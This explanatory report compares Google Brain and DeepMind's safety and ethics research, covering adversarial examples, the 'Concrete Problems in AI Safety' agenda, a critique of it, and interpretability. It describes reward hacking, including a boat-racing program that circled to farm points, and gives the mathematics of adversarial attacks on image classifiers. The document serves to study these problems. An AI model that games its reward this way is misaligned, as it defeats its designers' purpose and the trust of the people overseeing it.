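# Google Brain and DeepMind: Comparing Two Google Laboratories on Safety and Ethics

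## Two AI laboratories in one company

Google Brain and DeepMind were separate artificial intelligence laboratories owned by Google, and later by its parent company, Alphabet. Brain developed inside Google in California, while DeepMind was a London start-up that Google bought in January 2014. The company merged them into a single laboratory, Google DeepMind, in April 2023. Both worked on machine learning, in which programs learn from data or experience instead of following rules a programmer has written. Several of the methods behind today's AI systems came from one or the other.

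Google Brain and DeepMind began with different purposes. DeepMind's founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. One founder, Shane Legg, had already argued that such a system might bring disaster. Guarding against that danger was part of DeepMind's aim from the start, while Google Brain had no such aim. Because the two laboratories then spent nine years under one owner, they offer a rare chance to examine whether a founding concern for safety changes what a laboratory later does.

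Two bodies of research deal with the dangers of AI. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, behave as their designers intend. It covers problems such as a future system that scores well on its assigned goal while defeating the purpose of that goal. AI ethics is research on harms to people from AI in use, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and lack of accountability. An example is a face-recognition program that makes more mistakes on darker skin. DeepMind's founders worried mainly about future systems, so a comparison that counted only technical safety would favour DeepMind from the start and leave out most of what Google's internal critics complained about.

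### Google Brain

Brain started in 2011 at X, Google's unit for speculative projects, as a collaboration between two Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado, and Andrew Ng, a professor at Stanford. According to Google DeepMind's history of the two laboratories, Brain's brief was to explore how modern AI could transform Google's products and services. The team used deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of simple computing units to pick out useful features of data for themselves. In 2012 the team trained a large network on 10 million images from YouTube videos, and it learned to recognise cats although none of the images were labelled as showing one.

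Brain went on to produce several widely used tools. Dean's *Scaling Machine Learning with TensorFlow* lists among the highlights a method for representing words as numbers (2013), a method for turning one sequence of words into another (2014) and neural machine translation (2016). In 2015 Google released TensorFlow, a free software library for building and training neural networks. In 2017 Brain researchers introduced the Transformer, a neural network design they first built for translation. Almost all large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use it.

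Google Brain's motto was "Make machines intelligent. Improve people's lives." Its researchers chose their own projects because, as Dean (2017) explained in *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research*, the hardest problems in machine learning called for the broadest exploration of new ideas. According to the team's mission page, they also decided how closely to work with Google's product teams. The team kept a spread of projects because many advances would take years to become useful. The team's work usually led to published papers. At NIPS 2017, one of the field's main conferences, reviewers accepted 23 Brain papers, 42% of those the team submitted, compared with a conference average of 20%.

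*Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023) is by a former employee who worked at Brain on machine learning for smell and whom Google laid off in January 2023. He suggests that Google funded the lab for prestige that helped with hiring, the occasional hugely profitable discovery, a lead over competitors, growth in fields from which Google stood to gain, and experts on call in case a rival surprised the company. For some time, Google also tied researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work. The reasons he gives are his own inferences about his employer's motives, and none of them concerns safety.

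Neither Dean's post nor the mission page mentions safety, but this omission is limited evidence about Brain's research, because researchers there were free to choose their subjects. Those who cared about the dangers of AI could build a research agenda around them without a mandate, though nobody was required to work on them. The amount of safety and ethics research at Brain therefore depended heavily on who worked there, and the mission gave the company no special reason to support such work when it became inconvenient.

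### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. Hassabis had degrees in computer science and neuroscience, and he had met Legg the year before at University College London. Their laboratory combined machine learning with neuroscience, mathematics and engineering to build general systems, which it tested on games. Its early specialty was deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. One such program, DQN, learned to play 49 Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. The variety mattered because a single method that can learn 49 games is a small step towards generality. AlphaGo, which DeepMind unveiled in 2015, went on to beat the world's best players of the board game Go.

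Legg set out his views on the risks of AGI before the company existed. In the last chapter of his 2008 doctoral thesis, he argued that nobody could rule out the arrival of truly intelligent machines in the foreseeable future. He wrote that the consequences would be so large that even a small probability justified preparing early, and that waiting until the event looked likely would leave too little time to think it through. He thought careful preparation might bring great prosperity as well as avert disaster. On 31 October 2009 he gave a talk on superintelligent machines to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reported that the last of its 43 slides was titled "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario".

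Seven months after DeepMind's founding, Legg answered a written questionnaire on AI risk. He put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. He gave a chance of "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" that badly made AI would wipe out humanity within about a year of reaching human level, and added that he thought nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He wanted more awareness of the danger, but cautioned that if companies and governments began to panic in secret, they might start an arms race.

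These statements did not amount to a plan to put safety before progress. Asked in the questionnaire whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to build AGI, Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers could not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, and he thought abstract analysis without that knowledge would be shaky. In a 2009 blog post, he had already favoured a parent organisation that would back several promising teams, drop those that stalled, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress towards AGI, the emphasis would shift to making its design as safe as possible. He preferred this to a single centrally coordinated project aimed at a provably correct design, which he took to be the approach favoured by the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit that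 studied AI risk. He thought a bet on one tightly constrained approach was almost certain to fail.

If DeepMind followed anything like this scheme, it could have devoted most of its staff and money to capability research for years without contradicting its founding safety mission. A thin early record of safety papers would then be only weak evidence against the mission. This makes the mission harder to test, because its main promise concerned a stage that DeepMind had not yet reached.

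Legg was only one of three founders, but he was well placed to act on his opinions. By 2017 his job as chief scientist included supervising recruitment, helping to decide where DeepMind should focus and leading its work on AI safety. The magazine feature *DeepMind and Google* put DeepMind's early fundraising at £2m, of which the investor Peter Thiel contributed £1.4m. But Thiel had said in a 2009 talk that his biggest fear for the future was that the great leap in machine intelligence would take too long to come.

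The early evidence about Hassabis is mostly the conditions he set when selling DeepMind. Google paid about $600m in January 2014, and Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, according to Fortune (2026). TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that he obtained a pledge that Google would never use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes, which Google has since abandoned. Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* described a board that would consider the dangers of AI. Founders who cared only about price would probably not have asked for such things. But Hassabis has made AGI his life's goal, and AGI research needs computing power that only a few companies have, so selling to Google served that goal whatever he thought about the risks.

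### What Brain can tell us about DeepMind, and about Google

To find out what a feature does, researchers use a comparator, or control group, that lacks the feature to estimate what would have happened without it. In a drug trial, the comparator is the group of patients who do not receive the drug. Brain is a natural candidate for a comparator to DeepMind, but two separate questions are often treated as one, so it matters what one wants to estimate.

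One question is what DeepMind's safety mission changed in the laboratory's own behaviour. Another is what Google would have done about AI safety and ethics had it never owned DeepMind. The answers could easily differ. The mission might have shaped a great deal inside DeepMind while Google carried on as before. Or DeepMind might have behaved much like any other laboratory, but its arrival might have changed Google by making AGI a respectable subject there.

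The ideal comparison for DeepMind would be an identical laboratory whose founders had no concern about safety. Brain is the nearest thing available. It had the same owner in the same decade, did similar science and competed for similar recruits. If both laboratories did the same thing in a similar situation, DeepMind's mission is a poor explanation of it unless DeepMind had influenced Brain. If they did different things, the mission is only one possible explanation, because DeepMind also had its headquarters in another country, fewer ties to Google's products and a different style of management. The former Brain employee, who saw DeepMind only from the outside, called its culture "top-down" and Brain's "bottom-up". This difference matters because leaders who direct research can turn a founding mission into a programme of work, whereas even a sincere mission might have had less effect where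 researchers direct themselves.

For the question about Google, the ideal comparison would instead be a Google without DeepMind. Brain fits that description only from 2011 to the end of 2013, before most of the events worth comparing. After that, the two laboratories were in steady contact. Google counted AlphaGo among the systems that used Brain's technology, and according to Google's description of the Brain team, it had a group in London, where DeepMind was based.

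According to Fortune, Google's purchase of DeepMind frightened Elon Musk so much that he and Sam Altman set up a rival, OpenAI. This account is simplified, and Musk may have had other reasons. But if it is even partly right, Google might never have faced the competitor whose chatbot, ChatGPT, upended its plans in late 2022 if it hadn't bought DeepMind. It might instead have faced a DeepMind owned by Facebook, and information about Brain can't tell us what would have happened.

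Suppose a Brain researcher published a paper on the dangers of advanced AI in 2018. For the question about DeepMind, the paper would show that a laboratory can produce such work without a safety mission. For the question about Google, it would be ambiguous, because the researcher might have taken up the subject even if no one at DeepMind had been working on it. The comparison is most informative alongside dates and biographies, which can sometimes resolve this ambiguity. Research that Brain began before January 2014 cannot be a result of Google's purchase of DeepMind, and a researcher who moved between the laboratories may have brought an interest along.

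### Whose work counts as Brain's

Google used several overlapping names for its AI research. Google Research was a division of the company, and Dean placed Brain among the division's teams. Google AI was a broader label, and Google (2018) described Brain as "one part of the overall Google AI effort". So an author who lists "Google" or "Google Research" as an affiliation may have worked at Brain or elsewhere at Google.

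Whether a team counts as part of Brain matters most for the Ethical AI team, which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led together until 2020–2021. Gebru's manager was Samy Bengio, a senior member of Brain, and Megan Kacholia, a Brain vice-president, asked for the retraction of a disputed paper of Gebru's in 2020. On that evidence the team belonged to Brain, so Brain's record should include both the team's papers and the treatment of its leaders. One could instead assign the team to Google Research at large, but then both would have to be left out of Brain's record.

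In general, this report counts a paper as Brain's if a member of Brain, including the Ethical AI team, led or jointly led it, regardless of which Google name appears under the title. A third of Brain's papers in 2017 had at least one author from another institution. These papers still count as Brain's, but the outside authors share the credit and may sometimes have contributed the idea. A paper that members of Brain and DeepMind led together counts as joint work, and is stronger evidence of contact between the laboratories than of any difference between them.

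Systems and decisions need to be attributed separately. Google DeepMind's history credits Brain with the language models LaMDA and PaLM and with Imagen, which generates pictures from written descriptions, so these count as Brain's systems. A decision to release or hold back one of them is Brain's only if Brain's own managers made it. If executives above them made it, it is evidence about Google rather than Brain. The same holds for company-wide rules, such as Google's internal review of research papers before publication. Attribution is simpler for DeepMind, except that the London company also called itself Google DeepMind for about two years after the purchase. That name is best kept for the merged laboratory of 2023.

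This report compares the two laboratories' research on safety and ethics, treatment of internal critics, decisions about releasing systems, and governance, meaning who had the formal power to overrule whom.

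## Adversarial examples and Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Google researchers outside DeepMind helped write two papers that gave technical AI safety some of its early problems. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (December 2013) described pictures that fool a neural network although they look normal to a person. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (June 2016) set out five ways a machine learning system might cause an accident. The first paper grew out of curiosity about what networks learn, while the second was written out of concern about harm and to show colleagues that they could study it.

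### Adversarial examples

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers and returns a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that changing those numbers so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference can change the label. They took a picture x that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label. An exact search was too hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's distance from the wrong label. They called the resulting pictures adversarial examples.

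The search succeeded on every picture they tried. They altered a variety of pictures until AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all of them as ostriches. They also fooled a car detector they had built on Brain's 2012 network, which had learned to recognise cats from YouTube videos.

Random noise does much less damage. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the team added so much noise that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The team also trained two networks on separate halves of the digits and tested one on adversarial examples made for the other. These caused errors 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the team enlarged the changes by about two-thirds, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with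 2.7% for noise. Adversarial examples made for one network could therefore fool another trained on different data, though less reliably.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but lie close to almost every normal picture, which would explain why nobody had come across them by chance. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, arguing that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear models.

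A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most a small amount ε. To raise the output as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. Each change then pushes the output upwards, by ε times the size of that input's weight. Altogether the output rises by

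ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

For example, if a model has 1,000 inputs with an average weight of 0.1, and ε is 0.01, the adversarial change to each input adds only 0.001 to the output on average. But the changes all push in the same direction, so together they add 1, which can easily be enough to change the answer. If the model turns its output into a probability with the usual logistic formula, a move from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" from 38% to 62%. With 10,000 inputs and the same average weight, the shift would be 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight in the smaller model has size 0.1, they typically move the output by only about 0.03.

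Neural networks are not linear, but engineers build them from parts that behave in nearly linear ways, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that the attack on linear models should therefore work on networks too. Their version, the fast gradient sign method, uses the change

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

In this formula, x is the picture, y is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. J is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction. This takes one gradient calculation, the kind engineers already use in training, whereas the 2013 method needed a long search for each picture.

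In an example that the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, the method altered a picture that a network had recognised as a panda, and the network then labelled it a gibbon. Each pixel changed by about the smallest amount that an ordinary image file can record. On the handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which still leaves the digits legible. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, a type of deep network then among the most accurate on this test, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

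Because the method was so cheap, the team could also use it as a remedy. In adversarial training, the network practises on normal pictures and on adversarial versions of them, which the computer keeps generating afresh as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two kinds of picture equal importance. They reported these error rates for maxout networks:

| Test digits | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
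|---|---|---|
| Normal, original network | 0.94% | 0.84% |
| Normal, larger network | 1.14% | 0.782% |
| Adversarial | 89.4% | 17.9% |

Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error rate on adversarial digits at 86% to 90%. Adversarial training did much better, but the network still misclassified more than one adversarial digit in six, and its average confidence in those mistakes was 81.4%.

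Later work made the remedy look weaker. According to the survey, researchers found that networks trained this way were better at resisting attackers who could see inside them than attackers who could not. This happened because the training had made the gradient a poor guide to the network's weak points without removing them, a problem called gradient masking. An attacker can get around this by designing the pictures on a different network. There is a slight hint of the same problem in the 2014 results, where adversarial digits made for the original network fooled the newly trained one 19.6% of the time, a little more often than digits made for it directly.

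The linear explanation held up reasonably well in tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, though they did not claim that it covered everything. If networks resemble linear models, a linear classifier should make the same mistakes as a deep network. When both were wrong about an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A deliberately non-linear network matched the deep network's wrong answer only 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. Its average confidence was just 1.2% when adversarial examples fooled it, but it generalised poorly, and the team could not train deeper versions that were both resistant and accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that, by favouring models that are easy to train, the field had ended up with models that are easily misled.

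The work was at least close to Brain, though neither paper lists Brain as an affiliation. The 2013 paper has seven authors, three of whom gave Google as their employer. The other four worked at New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook. The 2014 paper has three authors, all at Google. One of the networks in the 2013 experiments was Brain's, and the 2014 paper thanks Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado, two of Brain's founders, for comments on drafts.

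Szegedy and colleagues published "Intriguing properties of neural networks" a month before Google bought DeepMind, so their discovery of adversarial examples can't be a result of the purchase. It isn't evidence of an early concern for safety at Google either. That paper and "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" both treat adversarial examples as a puzzle about what networks learn and as a way to make networks more accurate, so a laboratory with no interest in the dangers of AI could have had good reasons to publish either one.

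### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) addressed accidents, defined as harmful behaviour that the designers of a machine learning system did not intend. Dario Amodei, who led the paper with Chris Olah, had trained as a physicist and worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu before joining Google.

Amodei described his motives in Conn (2016), *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He had noticed that a speech recogniser could be almost as good as a person on clear American speech but terrible on other accents or noisy recordings. He also mentioned that Google's own photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas. A year later, in Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an episode of the careers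 podcast 80,000 Hours, he attributed this error partly to training photographs that mostly showed white people. The software had also given no warning that the images were unlike those it was trained on. The incident belongs to AI ethics as much as to technical safety, because it was a racist insult to the people in the photographs and a textbook case of a system that fails on data that differ from its training data.

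Amodei had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers who warn about machines far more intelligent than people. He found their work thought-provoking but too abstract to act on. He told Wiblin that other machine learning researchers largely took AI safety to mean a fear that machines would turn on their makers. He wanted an agenda these researchers could test with experiments without taking a position on superintelligence.

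To get around the chicken-and-egg problem that Shane Legg had described, Amodei chose to study faults that already exist in simple systems and would probably persist in powerful ones. A robot that fails in an unfamiliar office has the same kind of fault as an AGI that fails when it moves from a simulation to the real world. Researchers could study the simple case now and update their methods as systems improved. He admitted that some dangers would probably be specific to powerful systems, and that the early work might not matter for them. He thought it was still worth doing because, at worst, it would produce some useful machine learning research.

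"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design process goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example. First, the designer may have given the robot the wrong objective. An objective function is the formula whose value a system learns to maximize, and in reinforcement learning it takes the form of a reward. If the formula is wrong, the system will misbehave even if it learns perfectly.

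The formula can be wrong because it leaves things out. A robot that earns points only for moving a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, and may knock it over if that saves time. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this the problem of *negative side effects*.

In *reward hacking*, the system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the task. A robot that earns points when it sees no mess could switch off its camera, and one that earns points for each mess it cleans up could make more mess. Sometimes a measure of success stops being reliable once it is used as a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. An office cleaner who uses a lot of bleach has usually done a lot of cleaning, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain. Adversarial examples could also make reward hacking possible. If a neural network judges whether the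 office is clean, a robot might find a scene that fools the network instead of cleaning.

Amodei told Wiblin that his team had trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit targets indefinitely, and never finished the race. He concluded that a designer can believe a reward function's meaning is clear and still get behaviour that nobody expected.

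Even a designer who knows the right objective may be unable to check often enough whether a system is meeting it. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of getting good behaviour from a limited amount of human attention. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. It could always get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but the constant questions would make it impractical. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a system might see its true reward only occasionally and learn to predict it from signs that are easier to observe, such as visible dirt on the floor. As a simple experiment, they proposed giving a program its reward in a random 10% of practice runs and measuring how much more slowly it learned.

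The remaining two problems can arise even when the objective is correct and easy to check. A learning system has to try things out, and some experiments are disastrous. *Safe exploration* means the robot can test different ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the conditions a system learned in and those it works in. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use chemicals that ruin an office, or try to wash the office dog with soap. The worst case is a system that performs badly with high confidence, because then no one knows to step in. Amodei saw adversarial examples as closely related to distributional shift. They also differ from the training data, but through a tiny, carefully chosen change to the input instead of a broad change of surroundings.

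Few of the individual ideas were new. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes safe exploration as already having a sizeable literature, and much of its section on distributional shift reviews existing statistical methods. There was less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, and the paper calls its own ideas on them preliminary. Its main contribution was to bring scattered topics together and propose experiments for them.

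### How to penalise side effects

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" makes the problem of side effects concrete with the example of a robot that might break a vase while moving a box. A designer can take away points for breaking the vase, but an office also contains sockets, walls, laptops and thousands of other things, and nobody can list every way to damage them. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty that a designer could add to any task. The robot would still earn points for moving the box, but would lose some for its effects on everything else. It is difficult to find a formula for those effects.

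An obvious candidate for the penalty is the distance between the present state of the world and its state when the robot started, which the paper writes as d(sᵢ, s₀). A broken vase increases this distance, so the robot would lose points for it. But if someone puts a cup of coffee on a desk, that also increases the distance, so the robot could gain points by taking the cup away. The formula fails because it penalises all change, which gives the robot the same incentive to undo anything else that people or nature do to the office.

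The designer could instead predict two futures, one in which the robot carries out its plan and one in which it follows a passive policy, such as standing still, and penalize the distance between them. The coffee no longer counts toward the penalty because it appears in both futures, while the broken vase appears only in the first.

But it isn't always clear what "passive" means. If the robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing may cause an accident, and the designer would then be comparing the plan with a future that includes the accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested replacing inaction with a behaviour known to be safe, even if inefficient, and improving on it step by step. This helps only if the designer already has such a behaviour.

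Both formulas also depend on how the designer describes the world and measures distance. If the description includes the position of each blade of an electric fan, the office changes constantly while the fan is on, but if it includes only whether the fan is running, nothing changes. The penalty for the same event could therefore be large or zero, depending on a choice the designer may have made for other reasons.

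A third approach penalises the robot's power to change things. The designer might not want the robot to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if its plan doesn't involve pouring the water out. Researchers already had a measure of this sort, called empowerment. It is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's future actions and the future state of its surroundings:

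empowerment = max I(actions; future state).

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Empowerment is high when an agent can reliably choose among many different futures. An agent in a locked room has little empowerment, and gains more if it finds the key.

A penalty on empowerment can misjudge harm because empowerment counts the futures an agent can choose between and ignores how much they differ. Suppose a robot can press a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes. The choice to press it or not is worth at most one bit. If a bystander writes down which of eight gestures the robot makes, the notes can come out in eight ways, which is worth three bits. The penalty would therefore treat the note-taking as three times as bad as the power cut. It could even reward destruction, because a robot that smashes a vase loses the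 option of smashing it later and so has less empowerment.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges that none of the three formulas works as it stands. It still treats empowerment as encouraging, because it shows that a simple mathematical quantity can capture something as general as influence over the world. The paper proposes testing improved penalties in a toy environment where a program has to move a block past vases that are in new places each time. The program would pass if it learned to avoid the vases without being explicitly told to. Passing this test would be a long way from making a robot safe, but a student could start work on it immediately, which was not true of the problems in most earlier writing about the dangers of AI.

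### An objection from real accidents

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, doubted that the five problems describe how AI systems hurt people. They worked at the AI Now Institute at New York University, and Raji had written about audits of face recognition with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of Google's Ethical AI team. For three of the problems, Raji and Dobbe found real cases that seemed to fit and looked at what had gone wrong.

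They chose two car crashes as examples for safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The car's human operator was looking at a phone, and Uber's managers rarely used their system for checking on operators. America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

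The other crash killed a Tesla driver near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when the car's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any moment. According to the NTSB, he relied too heavily on the automation and did not understand its limits, and Tesla's method of keeping drivers attentive did not work. In both cases the safety feature worked, but the people who were supposed to use it did not use it.

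"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" illustrated scalable oversight with a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a hospital in Houston had spent $62m over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from official guidelines and medical journals, an easily obtained substitute for clinical experience. When a new drug was approved on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines for treating lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. The project closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

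Raji and Dobbe objected to the assumption that side effects are accidental. They argued that a company may know its product harms other people and go ahead because it benefits. They cited Netflix, which faced a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. They also pointed to harms from building AI, such as poorly paid work labelling disturbing images, which no penalty in the robot's reward function would prevent. More generally, they complained that AI safety research concentrates on what developers can control and takes developers' good intentions for granted.

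Amodei and colleagues could answer much of this by pointing to the paper's scope. They confined it to accidents from the design and training of machine learning systems, and listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse and economic policy as separate subjects that also needed urgent work. They did not imply that an algorithm could make up for negligent managers, and they warned that better penalties for side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about each product.

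The cases also count less against the paper than Raji and Dobbe suggest. Each crash began with a perception failure, and a car that had recognised the pedestrian or the truck might have stopped in time even if people were supervising it badly. The Watson case comes close to illustrating the problem of scalable oversight, because the designers relied on a substitute for the data they wanted and the substitute proved inadequate.

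Still, the reply overlooks a gap in the paper. Amodei and colleagues defined an accident broadly enough to include the Uber crash, and one of their suggestions for safe exploration was to have a person check risky actions. They foresaw that the machine might act too often or too fast for the person to keep up, but they did not discuss a person who has stopped watching or an employer who doesn't care. Someone who worked only from their list could spend years studying when a machine should ask for help without finding out whether anyone was there to give it. The objection does not refute the five problems, but it is a good reason for a laboratory to fund more than technical safety. It applies to DeepMind as well, because Raji and Dobbe found the same gap in two concepts from papers that DeepMind's Laurent Orseau co-wrote.

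### Where the paper came from

Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané worked at Brain. The other three authors were Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. The paper counts as Brain's because Amodei and Olah led the work jointly, but some of its ideas came from elsewhere. Its discussion of rewards that a system sees only occasionally, for example, draws heavily on an earlier essay by Christiano. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's part of the work.

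The two leaders' interest in doing good also predates their time at Brain. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah recalled that he and Amodei were already friends in about 2012, when Amodei was a graduate student giving an imprudent share of his stipend to GiveWell, a group that recommends charities. Through this Amodei met Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, and the three had dinner together. Four years later, Karnofsky's name appeared in the paper's acknowledgements. Olah also tried to talk to colleagues at Brain about effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others and in which concern about AI is common, but he thought he had mostly confused them. This suggests that Brain hired people who already cared about such things rather than causing them to care.

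Brain supported the paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* thanks the team for a supportive environment and for encouraging publication. Thanking an employer is partly a courtesy, but Google also announced the paper on its research blog. In that post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) said the five problems were minor at the time but would matter for future systems. Corrado commented on the paper in detail, and Dean took part in discussions about it. In 2016, then, a group at Brain could write about the dangers of advanced AI with its leaders' approval, although the laboratory's mission did not call for such work.

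DeepMind had some contact with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which thanks Legg, Orseau and Victoria Krakovna, among others, for detailed feedback. The acknowledgements do not list employers, and Krakovna may not yet have worked at DeepMind, but all three later published together on AI safety. Their feedback could have been anything from a few corrections to a new section. When Amodei explained the paper's origins to Conn and Wiblin, he credited his experience with speech recognition, earlier writers on AI risk and his co-authors, and did not mention DeepMind. Still, the contact makes the paper weaker evidence of what Google would have produced without DeepMind than the 2013 paper on adversarial examples is.

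Amodei left Brain for OpenAI in about July 2016, within weeks of publication, and so did not stay to carry out the agenda. He told Wiblin that he chose OpenAI because it had very talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside AI research. He did not complain about Google, so his departure doesn't show that Brain had discouraged him. But he thought OpenAI and DeepMind had a similar focus on safety, and pointed out that both had safety teams.

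Christiano followed him, and by July 2017 the two made up OpenAI's safety team, with a third member about to start. They had just published a method for teaching a program a goal by asking people which of two short clips of its behaviour they preferred. The method was a direct attempt at scalable oversight, a problem from the agenda the two had co-written and Brain had published a year earlier. Their co-authors on the new paper included Legg and two others at DeepMind.

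Olah stayed longer at Brain, where he worked mainly on visualizing what happens inside neural networks. When he wanted to build a research group around this work, he discussed it with his manager and Dean. He described both as incredibly supportive, and they all agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. He moved to OpenAI to set up the group, and later left with several colleagues to help start another laboratory focused on large models and safety.

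## Interpretability research at Google Brain

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. A classifier can give right answers for wrong reasons, and people who check only its answers may not notice until conditions change. This worries technical safety researchers. It also worries ethics researchers because the wrong reason may be someone's sex or race. Chris Olah and Been Kim led much of Brain's early work on the subject. Olah visualized what a network had learned, and Kim measured whether familiar concepts, such as stripes, affected a network's answers.

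### Pictures of what a network has learned

Feature visualisation reverses the usual training of an image classifier by keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the picture. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with random noise and gradually changed it towards whatever a network classified as a banana. This worked only when they also required the picture to share simple properties of natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels.

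When Google researchers used an image-recognition network to generate pictures of dumbbells, the pictures also showed muscular arms. The researchers guessed that the network's training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Tests on similar photographs might have missed this mistake, because those dumbbells would have had arms holding them too.

In a variant later known as DeepDream, the team started from an ordinary photograph, picked a layer of the network and amplified whatever that layer had detected. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, the program made it look more like one. The network then detected the bird more strongly on the next pass, and the process repeated until a detailed bird appeared in the sky. The post describes Olah as an intern and does not mention Brain, but 80,000 Hours places the work there.

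Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, turned the trick into a more careful method. They published it in Distill, an online journal that Olah helped to found. The researcher first chooses a target inside the network, such as a single unit or a channel, which is one detector applied at every position in the picture. If a(x) is the target's activation on picture x, the basic step is

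x ← x + η∇ₓa(x),

where η is a small step size. Repeating the step produces a picture that excites the target more and more. Attackers use a similar gradient to make adversarial examples, and the plain version of the method runs into them. It yields a mess of fine patterns that excite the unit strongly and look like nothing.

One remedy is to penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also removes genuine edges. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined small changes of this kind with a way of describing pictures that made fine noise slower to form, and ran 2,560 steps. Adding a second model that has learned what photographs look like can make the pictures more realistic, but it is then hard to tell which details came from the network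 under study.

The real photographs that activate a unit most strongly can mislead, because they also contain things that merely accompany the cause, as the arm accompanied the dumbbell. A single artificial picture can mislead too. One unit's picture showed the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The team then generated several pictures at once, adding a reward for differences between them. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Real photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that strongly activated the unit showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

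Other units made less sense, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. The team concluded that single units may be the wrong thing to study, and that combinations of units, which one can treat as directions in a space of activations, might be better. They said they had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions.

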